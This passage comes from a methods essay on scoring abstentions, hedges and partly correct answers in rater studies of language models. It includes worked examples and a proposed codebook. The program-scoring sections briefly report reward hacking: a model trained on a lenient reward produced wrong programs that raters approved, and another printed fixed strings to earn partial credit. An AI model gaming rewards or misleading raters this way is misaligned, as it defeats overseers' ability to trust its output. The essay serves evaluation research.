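| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 48% | 10% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 40% | 6% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 47% | 9% |
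| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 43% | 78% | 32% |

The model still answered 69% of the questions after the penalty for an error rose from 1 to 100, although at that penalty it should have answered only when it was almost certain. A reward of 40 for abstaining did change its behaviour, but it still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining would have earned more than even a certain answer.

The full I-CALM prompt includes payoffs, a request for the model's confidence, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Zong and colleagues measure how well a model chooses its abstentions by taking the share of wrong answers it withholds and subtracting the share of right answers it withholds. Averaged over three models, I-CALM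 scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative that withheld equally many answers. For GPT-5 mini alone, a cut-off on the model's stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM.

Inviting a model to say "I don't know" can have a larger effect than any of these payoffs. With that invitation, the share of questions that the model answered fell to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. A study that states a threshold in the prompt therefore needs to keep the rest of the prompt identical before and after training.

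### Scoring schemes from schools

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with six scoring schemes from educational testing, using 31 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Negative marking is the closest of the six to the threshold rule. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with n options. A random guess has an expected score of zero, so the threshold is 1/n, or 25% with four options. A test-taker who can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing among the others.

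Negative marking ranked the models much as accuracy did, probably because its threshold is so low that a model seldom has good reason to abstain. A harsher penalty might therefore change the ranking. The scheme did reveal differences in behaviour. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, for example, while the older Command-R+ often did.

Confidence-based marking replaces abstention with three levels of confidence. An answer marked "low" scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, "medium" scores 2 or −2, and "high" scores 3 or −6. "Medium" has the highest expected score when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and "high" does above 80%. A rater study could use this scheme to record a model's doubt while still giving raters an answer to judge. Confidence-based marking also ranked models much as accuracy did.

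The larger changes in ranking came from schemes that reward other abilities, such as ruling out wrong options, spreading probability across the options or correcting a mistake after feedback. Letting a model try again until it was right often produced the ranking that best matched users' preferences on the website LLM Arena. The paper concludes that no scheme is best overall, because the choice depends on which ability a researcher values. The choice of threshold also depends on what the researcher values.

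### Who chooses the threshold

A threshold of 0.75 is no better justified than one of 0.6, yet the choice could decide which model wins. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that grading can be objective even if the thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the prompt states them. A good model could then adapt to each threshold and score highest at all of them. Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains often would win under some penalties and one that rarely abstains would win under others.

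This is a good defence of the test as a measure of whether models adapt. It helps less in judging whether preference training made a model more useful, because that still depends on how much errors harm its users. Rater studies can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting scores at several thresholds, along with the break-even threshold. If a study needs one main score, researchers should state its threshold before collecting the data.

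A single penalty treats all errors alike. Telling someone that they can safely take 5 grams of paracetamol a day gets the same penalty as telling them they can take 40 grams. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argue that it improves on a division into only correct and incorrect because it allows for abstentions.

### Whether models respond to the stated cost

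There is fairly strong evidence that stated costs have little effect on models' behaviour, at least for older and smaller models. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), an early test of the idea, used a prompt that listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Moon reports that its models refused more as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximise their score.

Later results were worse. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention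 on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed as the penalty rose from 0 to 100. The models would have scored much better if a program had used their stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer.

These studies used penalties, whereas Kalai and colleagues used rewards for abstaining and saw a clearer response. The I-CALM results suggest that this difference matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties on a small scale and saw similar performance. And when Moon gave small open models the reward wording, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point, while adding a line that restricted the reply format raised it from 20% to 91%.

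Kalai and colleagues propose testing how well a model follows the rule by comparing its accuracy and errors across thresholds. They don't claim that existing models follow it well, but they argue that developers would have a reason to improve if major benchmarks scored models this way. Training can change how often a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties in the reward.

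| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | Almost none | −0.25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 34% | 0.35 |

The second copy is 26 points less accurate but scores better when errors are heavily penalized. Training fixed how cautious each copy is, though. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly, and it did not match the separately trained copies.

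In a rater study, a weak response to the instruction mainly makes the score harder to interpret. The score still measures what the model's replies would be worth to someone who faces the stated costs, but a low score may mean that the model knew too little, misjudged its own knowledge or ignored the instruction. With the instruction, raters would also see replies that differ from what people ordinarily get, because users rarely state a threshold in real prompts, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A study of ordinary use could leave the instruction out of the prompt and apply the penalty only when scoring.

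### What the score leaves out about raters

The threshold score gives a rater study a principled weight for abstentions, but it doesn't measure how raters judge the answers. In the 200-question example, the untrained model scores −0.40 at a threshold of 0.75 whether the raters approve all 60 of its wrong answers or none. The fall to −0.925 after training shows that the model gave more wrong answers, but the score would fall just as far if those answers had become less convincing. The study still needs the false positive rate among wrong answers to find out whether raters were easier to fool.

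Researchers who want one figure for the model and its raters together could count only approved answers. Before training, the raters approved 80 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 points per error, that gives (80 − 72)/200, or 0.04. This treats a wrong answer that the raters caught as no worse than an abstention, which is reasonable if checking takes little effort. Like the false positive rate, this figure can change just because the model answers more questions, so researchers should report both.

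The threshold rule can also improve how a study pays its raters. The rates Wen and colleagues paid for judging programs made a fully confident verdict more profitable than "unsure", by the general formula, whenever a rater had more than a 12.5% chance of being right. If the study had wanted raters to say "unsure" whenever they were less than 75% certain, it would have had to pay $7 for that answer instead of $2.

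## Deciding whether a reply is an answer, a hedge or an abstention

Before researchers can apply any of these scoring rules, someone has to classify each reply as an answer, a hedge or an abstention. The invented examples so far included the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Real models write free text, and two careful coders can classify it differently and so get different results for the same model and raters.

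### Five replies that divide coders

Suppose the question is how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and the answer key gives 4 grams. These invented replies are all hard to classify.

- Right answer under heavy caveats: "I'm not sure, I'm no doctor and I could easily be wrong, but I think it's 4 grams."
- Wrong answer under heavy caveats: "I'm not sure, I'm no doctor and I could easily be wrong, but I think it's 6 grams."
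- Several candidates: "Sources differ. It's 3, 4 or 6 grams."
- Refusal that leaks an answer: "I can't advise on doses. A pharmacist can explain the usual 4-gram limit."
- Answer later withdrawn: "It's 4 grams. Actually, I can't vouch for that, so please ignore it. I don't know."

| Reply | Binary | Attempted-only | Three-outcome | Score at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with caveats | Correct | Correct or dropped | Correct or abstention | 1 or 0 |
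| Wrong, with caveats | Incorrect | Wrong or dropped | Wrong or abstention | −3 or 0 |
| Several candidates | Usually incorrect | Wrong or dropped | Wrong or abstention | −3 or 0 |
| Leaked answer | Correct or incorrect | Correct or dropped | Correct or abstention | 1 or 0 |
| Withdrawn answer | Correct or incorrect | Correct or dropped | Correct or abstention | 1 or 0 |

Most cells have two entries because these positions are rules for counting abstentions, and a coder must first decide which replies are abstentions. Binary coding removes that decision for the two replies with caveats, but the coder still has to decide whether a leaked or withdrawn figure is the model's answer.

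Whatever rule coders adopt for caveats, they need to apply it to right and wrong answers alike. Crediting the hedged 4 grams as correct but excusing the hedged 6 grams as an abstention because it came with a warning would inflate accuracy. A model that guessed at 100 questions, hedged every guess and got 30 right would then have 30 correct answers and no wrong ones, for an attempted-only accuracy of 100%. SimpleQA's graders avoid this by ignoring caveats, and Zhou and colleagues avoided it by grouping hedges with avoidant replies.

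A list of candidate answers offers a similar loophole. A long enough list will nearly always include the right answer, which is a good reason not to mark it correct. It is less clear whether such a list is an error or an abstention, and SimpleQA Verified moved these lists from one category to the other.

How to classify the leaked answer depends largely on the study's purpose. Li and colleagues would count this reply as full compliance because a reader who wanted the figure now has it. If the leaked figure were wrong, say 6 grams, it could mislead a reader as effectively as a direct answer, so a study of persuasion that counted the reply as an abstention would miss an error.

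The withdrawn answer is the only one of the five whose effect depends on how much of it someone reads. A reader who finishes it sees that the figure is withdrawn, but one in a hurry may stop after the first sentence.

### The same 200 replies sorted in two ways

Suppose a model is asked 200 questions and gives 80 plain right answers, 40 plain wrong answers and 20 plain abstentions. The other 60 replies are hard cases: 20 right and 15 wrong answers with heavy caveats, 15 lists of candidates, 5 refusals that reveal the right answer, and 5 right answers that the model later withdraws. Raters approve 16 of the plain wrong answers, 3 of the wrong answers with caveats and 2 of the lists.

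One coder counts any reply that states an answer as an answer and marks the lists as wrong. Another counts only committed answers and codes all 60 hard cases as abstentions.

| Measure | Any stated answer counts | Only committed answers count |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 110, 70, 20 | 80, 40, 80 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy out of all questions | 55% | 40% |
| Accuracy out of attempted questions | 61% | 67% |
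| False positive rate among wrong answers | 21/70 = 30% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Undetected errors per question | 10.5% | 8% |

The stricter coder's labels make the model look worse on one measure of accuracy and better on the other, and make the raters look easier to fool. Even the rate of undetected errors per question changes. It stayed at 12% in the earlier example because everyone agreed on which replies were wrong answers, but these two coders disagree about that.

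### Moon's two codings of abstention

Moon provides the most detailed evidence of how much this matters. The study tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These covered four model families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages each: after training on example answers, after preference training, and at final release. The main question set was 1,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

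Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the models' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Moon measured this effect on 500 of the questions, at a stated threshold of 0.75.

With the line in place, the model already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for an increase. Raising the threshold to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. But abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. The line both names abstention as an option and restricts the format of the reply, and Moon could not fully separate the two effects. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Naming the option therefore probably matters more than restricting the format.

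Moon coded the replies in two main ways. One used a language model, Qwen3-30B, with SimpleQA's grading instructions to classify each reply by whether its content attempted an answer. The other used a simple program to search the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". The program would code the invented reply that begins "I'm not sure" as an abstention, even though the reply then gives the right figure. It would also code the withdrawn answer as correct, because the first sentence contains no such phrase.

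Without the "I abstain" line, the model grader and the program both found an abstention in 12.7% of replies at a threshold of 0.75. In another 7.7%, the model grader found an abstention that the first sentence did not declare. Nearly all the declared abstentions came from OLMo 3. The final version of SmolLM3 abstained on 10% of questions according to the model grader and 0.1% according to the program.

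The choice of coding also changes how much preference training appears to have affected OLMo 3.

| How abstentions were coded | After example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the content | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| From phrases in the first sentence | 36% | 73% | 62% |

When replies were coded by content, preference training raised abstention by 22 points and later training left it there. A program that coded the same replies by opening phrase showed a rise of 37 points, then a drop of about 10. A researcher who used only the program would report a drop that doesn't appear when replies are coded by content.

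The two codings differed most for RL-Zero General, a reasoning version of OLMo 3, with abstention rates of 20% and 1% on the same 200 questions. This model's output never marks where the reasoning ends, so both methods had to use the whole transcript. Moon did not resolve the difference.

Scores differ too. At a threshold of 0.75, the final OLMo 3 scored −0.234 per question on one measure and −0.543 on another, a gap of 0.309. The coding of abstentions accounts for 0.273 of that gap. Most of the effect comes from 143 replies out of 1,000 that the grader took for abstentions and the program took for answers. The lower score treats each of these as the answer the model gave when told never to abstain, and only 18% of those were right. A wrong answer costs 3 points at this threshold, so the 143 replies contribute

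143 × (0.18 − 0.82 × 3) / 1,000 ≈ −0.33.

Another 64 replies that only the program counted as abstentions offset part of this.

Unfinished replies are also hard to classify. The length limit cut off 11.2% of replies from the final version of OLMo 3. The model's score would be −0.14 if these all counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they all counted as wrong. An intermediate version of SmolLM3 had a positive score although 99% of its replies were cut off, which Moon attributes to the grader mistaking cut-off replies for abstentions.

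### Which coding matched people's labels

To check the graders, Moon labelled 300 replies as correct, wrong or abstaining without seeing which model had written them or how the graders had coded them. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately. Their labels agreed on 97.3% of the replies, and Moon then settled the eight disagreements.

| Coder | Agreement on 240 random replies | Agreement on 60 replies that Qwen3-30B and the program coded differently |
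|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, a second model grader | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| First-sentence program | 83.8% | 10.0% |

This is good evidence for coding from content, at least for short factual questions. It also shows how much a random sample can overstate a coder's accuracy, because most replies in such a sample are easy. In a later check of 100 replies, half of them chosen from three kinds of hard case, Qwen3-30B matched the settled labels on 89% of replies and the program matched them on 52%.

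The "I abstain" line nearly removes the coding problem, since the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies that followed it. But it would leave most rater studies with too little data. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered an average of about 45 of the 500 questions and got about seven wrong, far too few to estimate a false positive rate. A study could ask for a fixed abstention phrase without restricting the rest of the reply, but it would need a pilot to find out how many questions the models would still answer.

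### Phrases, length limits and extra columns

*MARO*, the study of question answering over Korean policy reports, uses a fixed rule with a separate category for hedges. A reply counts as a clean refusal if it contains the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. It counts as a hedge if it contains that phrase but is longer, or if it contains one of seven other phrases that admit a gap in the evidence. Any other reply counts as an answer.

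Ten of the study's 100 questions could not be answered from the reports. In the first of three runs, the MARO system hedged on nine of these and answered the other. A simpler system refused all ten, but it also refused 18 of the 90 answerable questions. MARO's rate of correct abstention is 90% if hedges count as abstentions and zero if they count as answers. One question asked for the 2024 budget of an on-demand bus service in the city of Cheongju. MARO's reply stated that the reports didn't give the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020. A reader who skimmed that reply could easily mistake a subsidy figure for the budget.

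Human reviewers recorded whether each reply to the ten unanswerable questions was a refusal. A language model judging the same replies matched their verdicts in 45 of 80 cases, only slightly better than a coin toss, while the phrase rule matched them in 67. So a model grader was the better coder in Moon's study, but it isn't always. Nobody checked the rule's distinction between hedges and answers against human judgement.

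A length limit is also risky in a study of preference training. Raters tend to favour longer replies, so training may add a paragraph of explanation to a refusal. Once the refusal passed 400 characters, it would be counted as a hedge, although the model was no more willing to answer than before.

Lists of hedging words can also flag words that don't express uncertainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", unless a word such as "not" or "never" appears within the three words before them. The list suits the moral judgements it was made for, but it would count "may" as a hedge in "You may take up to 4 grams a day", where the word means permission.

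A list made for one language may also fail in another. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the confidence markers in GPT-4o's Japanese replies weakened the claim, while 80% of those in its Mandarin replies strengthened it. These patterns broadly match how people use the two languages. A rule that counted any weakening word as a hedge would make the model seem far less committed in Japanese, perhaps only because it was following normal Japanese usage.

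Automatic scoring can count a hedge as a full success. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that turn questions into database queries. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and the model could ask a simulated user to clarify. For instance, a request for students' email addresses is ambiguous if the database has separate columns for personal and university addresses. A model that returns both columns is marked correct under either reading, because the scoring accepts extra columns.

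For questions where several columns had similar names, 1,295 of the 4,333 correct answers (29.9%) were hedges of this kind, compared with at most 0.8% in any other category. Across all categories, 97% of the hedges came in conversations where the model had not obtained the missing information from the user, so most hedges took the place of a clarifying question.

The table shows results for three of the ten models on the questions with similar column names, when the models were told what kind of ambiguity to expect.

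| Model | Accuracy if hedges count as correct | Accuracy if hedges count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.3% | 73.4% |

When hedges count as wrong, Qwen3.5 falls from second place to eighth and Qwen2.5-32B rises to second. Neither ranking is obviously the fair one, because a person can quickly pick the right column from two labelled columns of addresses, but a program that expects a single column may fail. Sullutrone and colleagues also report a stricter measure, in which two users mean different things by the same question and the model must give each user the result they wanted without the other's.

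### How people react to hedged answers

Coders have little reason to record hedges if readers ignore them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged what an AI partner told them. Adding hedges to exactly the turns on which the partner was wrong reduced acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, and people's ratings of the turns' correctness from 63.4 to 46.1 out of 100. The hedges therefore helped people avoid errors, though the result rests on only 36 hedged turns.

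Hedges were less useful when they came from the partner's own estimate of its uncertainty. Of these hedges, 29 were on wrong turns and 13 on right ones. Right turns with a hedge had an average correctness rating of 59.3, compared with 81.9 for right turns without one. In a rater study, hedges like these would lower the false positive rate but raise the false negative rate. If preference training then removed them, raters would approve more wrong answers even though the figures and arguments in those answers had not changed.

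*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research that similarly found that a hedged tone lowers trust, and a confident tone raises it even when the answer is wrong. In its own experiment, the researchers randomly gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not it contained an error. They swapped only words such as "might" and "definitely", and checked that the edits didn't change other features such as length. A rater study could edit a sample of its wrong answers in the same way. If adding the untrained model's caveats to the trained model's answers lowered approval, tone would explain at least part of the difference in approval between the two models.

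Coders should not infer a probability from a reply's wording. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that the confidence behind a given expression varies considerably between sets of questions, and that different expressions often overlap in the confidence they reflect. The paper includes a grading prompt for scoring assertiveness from 0 to 1, in which "likely" rates as more assertive than "probable". Few human coders would reliably draw the same distinction. Recording whether a reply expresses doubt about its answer is safer than grading how much doubt it expresses.

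### "Is this correct?" and "Is this a good reply?"

How raters treat a hedge also depends on whether they are asked if a reply is correct or if it is good. If the limit is 4 grams, a rater who knows this will say that "Probably 6 grams, but check the packet first" is incorrect, but might still call it a good reply because anyone who follows the advice will find the right figure. "I don't know" also isn't a correct answer but may pass as a good reply. A rater can also accept the figure in "Probably 4 grams, but check the packet first" as correct and still find the reply unhelpfully vague.

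Suppose a model gives 60 wrong answers before preference training, 20 of them hedged, and raters believe 24 of the 60. If researchers ask whether each answer is correct, raters approve 24, or 40%. If researchers ask whether each is a good reply, raters also approve 9 hedged answers that they don't believe but consider suitably cautious, which makes 33, or 55%. After training, the model gives 60 wrong answers with no hedges, and raters again believe 24, so both questions give 40%. Approval stays the same on the correctness question but falls 15 points on the quality question, although raters believe as many wrong answers as before.

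In *MARO*, human reviewers scored answers on a scale from 0 to 2. They rated MARO's answers 0.37 points higher than the simpler system's for completeness but 0.31 points lower for readability, with no reliable difference in correctness. A single question about quality would have combined all three, with weights that each reviewer chose and did not report.

Even a narrow question needs careful wording. One MARO reviewer misread the item about refusals as asking whether refusing would be appropriate, rather than whether the reply had refused. Researchers studying whether people believe errors should ask raters, "Is the answer given in this reply correct?", and let them choose "no answer given" or "unsure". If they also need to know whether a reply was helpful, they can ask that in a separate question afterwards.

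### A codebook for free-text replies

The following codebook records the hard cases separately, and the choice of rate comes later. Before coding starts, someone who won't code the replies shuffles together those from before and after training and removes the model's name and the raters' verdicts. The coders don't see the answer key until the last step, because a coder who knows that a tentative figure is right may be more likely to call it an answer.

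1. Did the reply finish? If a timeout or length limit cut it off before it gave an answer, code a technical failure and stop.
2. Does it state an answer to the question asked? If not, code an abstention and note whether the reason is lack of knowledge or policy. Last year's bus budget doesn't answer a question about this year's, but make a note of any such substitute.
3. Does it take the answer back? If it offers another, continue with the last one. If it offers nothing else, code a withdrawn answer and go to step 7.
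4. Does it decline to answer but state an answer anyway? If so, code a leaked answer and go to step 7.
5. Does it settle on one candidate? If not, code a list and go to step 7.
6. Does it express doubt about that candidate? "Probably" and "I could be wrong" count, but general advice to see a pharmacist doesn't. Code a hedged answer if there is doubt and a committed answer if there isn't.
7. Now open the key and mark every stated answer, including leaked and withdrawn ones, as right, wrong or partly correct. For a list, note whether it includes the right answer.

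| Invented reply | Code before opening the key | Mark after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| "…I could easily be wrong, but I think it's 4 grams." | Hedged answer | Right |
| "…I could easily be wrong, but I think it's 6 grams." | Hedged answer | Wrong |
| "Sources differ. It's 3, 4 or 6 grams." | List | Includes the right answer |
| "I can't advise on doses…the usual 4-gram limit." | Leaked answer | Right |
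| "It's 4 grams…please ignore it. I don't know." | Withdrawn answer | Right |

The researchers then decide, before they see any verdicts, which codes count as answers in the main result. For a study of persuasion, it seems reasonable to count hedged and leaked answers, because a rater can believe them, and to group lists and withdrawn answers with the abstentions. The 200 invented replies would then contain 105 right answers, 55 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Raters approved 19 of the 55 wrong answers, so the false positive rate would be 35%. The researchers should also report the rates from the other two ways of sorting the replies, which are 30% and 40%.

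Two people should independently code a shared sample of random replies with hard cases added. They should report their agreement separately for the random replies and the hard cases, and for replies from before and after training. If an automatic grader codes the remaining replies, researchers can test it on the same sample. In Moon's check, Qwen3-30B matched the settled labels on 97% of replies from the first training stage and 94% from each of the later two. With 100 replies per stage, that difference could be chance, but a larger one could be mistaken for an effect of training. Researchers can also use a second grader to check whether the main comparison holds under a different coding.

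## Counting partly correct programs and answers

Abstentions are hard to score because they make no claim, and partly correct answers are hard to score because only some of what they claim is true. If a model answers the paracetamol question with "4 grams, at least one hour apart", a rater who looks up only the daily limit will find nothing wrong, and one who looks up only the interval may reject the whole answer.

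Programs are the easiest place to study this, because researchers can count how many tests each one passes.

### Wrong programs that pass some of the tests

Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. The training reward required it to pass only the two simplest, defined as the tests that programs from the untrained model passed most often. A program that passed only 2 of 34 tests could therefore receive the full reward despite being incorrect. Raters in the pilot study also kept their own tests simple, avoiding complicated inputs such as large integers.

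The paper prints six pairs of wrong programs, with the two programs in each pair written for the same problem. In every pair, raters caught the error in the untrained model's program but missed the one in the trained model's. For four of the pairs, the paper also gives the share of tests each program passed.

| Pair | Tests passed by the untrained model's program (rejected) | Tests passed by the trained model's program (approved) |
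|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 32.6% |

In pairs 1 and 4, the approved program passed fewer tests than the rejected one. In pair 1, the untrained model's program had its faulty step in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead of separate functions, so the rater relied on tests, all of which the program passed.

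The raters' tests must have been much easier than the full set. If they had been a random sample of it, a program that passes 26.8% of tests would have passed four in a row about once in 200 attempts (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.5%). The trained model's program in pair 2 did pass four, and its rater was fully confident that it was correct. But Wen and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often raters prefer the worse program. The limits on prompt and program length that *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* describes may also have caused some of the failures.

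### How near-misses change the false positive rate

None of those eight programs came close to passing every test, but some wrong programs fail only narrowly. Suppose raters approve 80 of 100 programs that pass every test and 30 of 100 programs that each fail at least one. Of the failing programs, 25 are near-misses that pass at least 90% of the tests, and raters approve 15 of these.

| Near-misses count as | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Undetected errors per question |
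|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 100/200 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Correct | 125/200 = 62.5% | 15/75 = 20% | 30/125 = 24% | 15/200 = 7.5% |

If near-misses count as correct, the 15 that raters approved are no longer undetected errors, so the rate of undetected errors per question halves. The 10 that raters rejected become false negatives. Reclassifying abstentions in the earlier example did not change the rate of undetected errors, because raters had not approved any abstentions.

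The choice also affects comparisons before and after training. The raters here approve 60% of near-misses and 20% of the other wrong programs. Suppose training raises the number of near-misses from 25 to 50 of the 100 wrong programs, and raters judge each kind as before. They will then approve 30 near-misses and 10 others. Under all-or-nothing coding, the false positive rate rises from 30% to 40%, only because more of the wrong programs are near-misses. If near-misses are counted as correct, the rate stays at 20%.

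A rise like this is likely whenever raters depend on tests. A program that gives the right output for 95% of inputs passes three random tests 86% of the time, while one that is right for half of them passes all three only 12.5% of the time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, only four pairs have published test results, which is too few to show whether preference training produced more near-misses. A study could check this by publishing how often raters approved programs that passed, for example, under 50%, 50 to 90% and over 90% of tests.

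### Four ways to code partial correctness

Researchers can require a program to pass every test, set a lower threshold, give fractional credit or judge how serious each defect is. To compare these methods on the 100 failing programs, suppose that the near-misses pass 95% of their tests on average and the others pass 40%, whether or not raters approved them. Suppose also that experts consider the defects serious in 40 of the programs and that raters approved 6 of those 40.

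| Coding | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 30/100 = 30% |
| Threshold of nine tests in ten | 15/75 = 20% |
| Fractional credit | 9.75/46.25 = 21% |
| Serious defects only | 6/40 = 15% |

Counting a program as correct only if it passes every test suits software that other software will depend on, because one wrong output can do damage long after anyone last looked at the code. This measure is also hard to game. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, reports only this stricter measure, not the share of tests passed.

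The weakness of all-or-nothing coding is that the verdict depends on the number of tests. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 2% chance of failing at least one of two random tests, a 29% chance with 34 tests and a 99% chance with 500. The same program could easily be counted as correct in one study and incorrect in another. All-or-nothing coding also puts a program that mishandles an empty list in the same category as one that prints zero every time.

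With a threshold, a program can have small faults and still count as correct. Every program falls into one of two categories, so the usual rates apply. But a threshold of nine in ten tests is no easier to defend than one of eight in ten, and what it requires varies between problems. A program must pass both tests on a problem that has two, but can fail three on a problem that has 34, and those three may be the only ones that test what the user cares about.

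The exact threshold for a pass mattered little in one study of code changes. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept proposed changes, and how far each change had got towards being acceptable. Counting every change rated above 80% as a pass gave much the same result as counting only the accepted changes, once METR had adjusted both results for how the maintainers rated code written by people.

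Fractional credit gives each program the share of tests it passes. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) gives a good rationale for it by separating two kinds of error. Functional error is the chance that a model's program differs from the correct one on at least one input. Pointwise error is the chance that it gives the wrong output for one typical input. Someone who will run a program once, on ordinary data, cares about pointwise error.

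A rater study can extend the idea to the false positive rate by weighting each wrong program by the share of tests it fails:

fractional false positive rate = failed shares of approved programs / failed shares of all programs.

In the example, this is (15 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.60) / (25 × 0.05 + 75 × 0.60), or 21%. Near-misses hardly affect the result because each has a weight of only 0.05.

The drawback of fractional credit is that a set of tests is rarely a sample of typical use. Testers deliberately include rare cases, and several tests may check the same thing. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that tests differ in hardness and should have different weights. Fractional credit can also reverse the ranking of two models. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reported both measures in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, for the problems that Wen and colleagues later used. On the interview-level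 problems, GPT-Neo passed 9.85% of tests and the larger GPT-2 model 9.11%, but GPT-2 fully solved 0.70% of the problems and GPT-Neo 0.57%. These are about 21 and 17 of the 3,000 problems, so chance could explain the reversal.

Training results suggest that programs that pass more tests are not reliably closer to being correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that rewarding models for the share of tests passed does not reliably make them better at programming than rewarding only complete success. A cruder form of partial credit did worse in *Agnostics* (2025), where a model earned 0.2 points for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output. The model learned to submit "drafts" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

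Judging severity comes closest to telling users what they need to know. METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and METR ranked these reasons roughly from least to most severe: poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to fix the problem. Researchers studying whether people miss dangerous errors would want to count the last two and could ignore the first.

But severity is a matter of opinion, and experts disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 program repairs, with five developers on each. All five agreed on only 118, or 62%. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged, although they rated about 85% of the set as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. In a rater study, this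 coding also brings human judgement into the ground truth used to test human judgement. The experts would need more time and better tools than the raters, and they shouldn't see the raters' verdicts.

All-or-nothing coding seems the best main measure for programs, mainly because it needs the fewest decisions and matches earlier studies. Publishing the share of tests each program passed takes no extra work and lets readers apply any threshold or fractional rule themselves.

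### Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

All-or-nothing scoring is only as strict as the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked one model's passing programs on problems with very few tests. Of 12 programs that passed both tests on a two-test problem, 8 were wrong. Of 6 that passed three tests, 1 was wrong.

They describe the error rate as below 1% because they divide the 8 false passes by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. This is the tests' false positive rate. But researchers who use these tests as ground truth need to know what share of the programs that pass are wrong, which was two thirds for the two-test problems. That share is much higher because the model solved very few problems, so false passes outnumbered real solutions.

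*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that adding tests and dropping poorly tested problems cut its dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Even then, the tests for many problems accepted programs that were only partly correct because they solved the problem but ran too slowly.

Recent measurements come mostly from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined repairs from three tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original problem. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing repairs failed. The researchers also had a language model write new tests to expose differences from the developers' repairs, and 29.6% of the passing repairs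 behaved differently.

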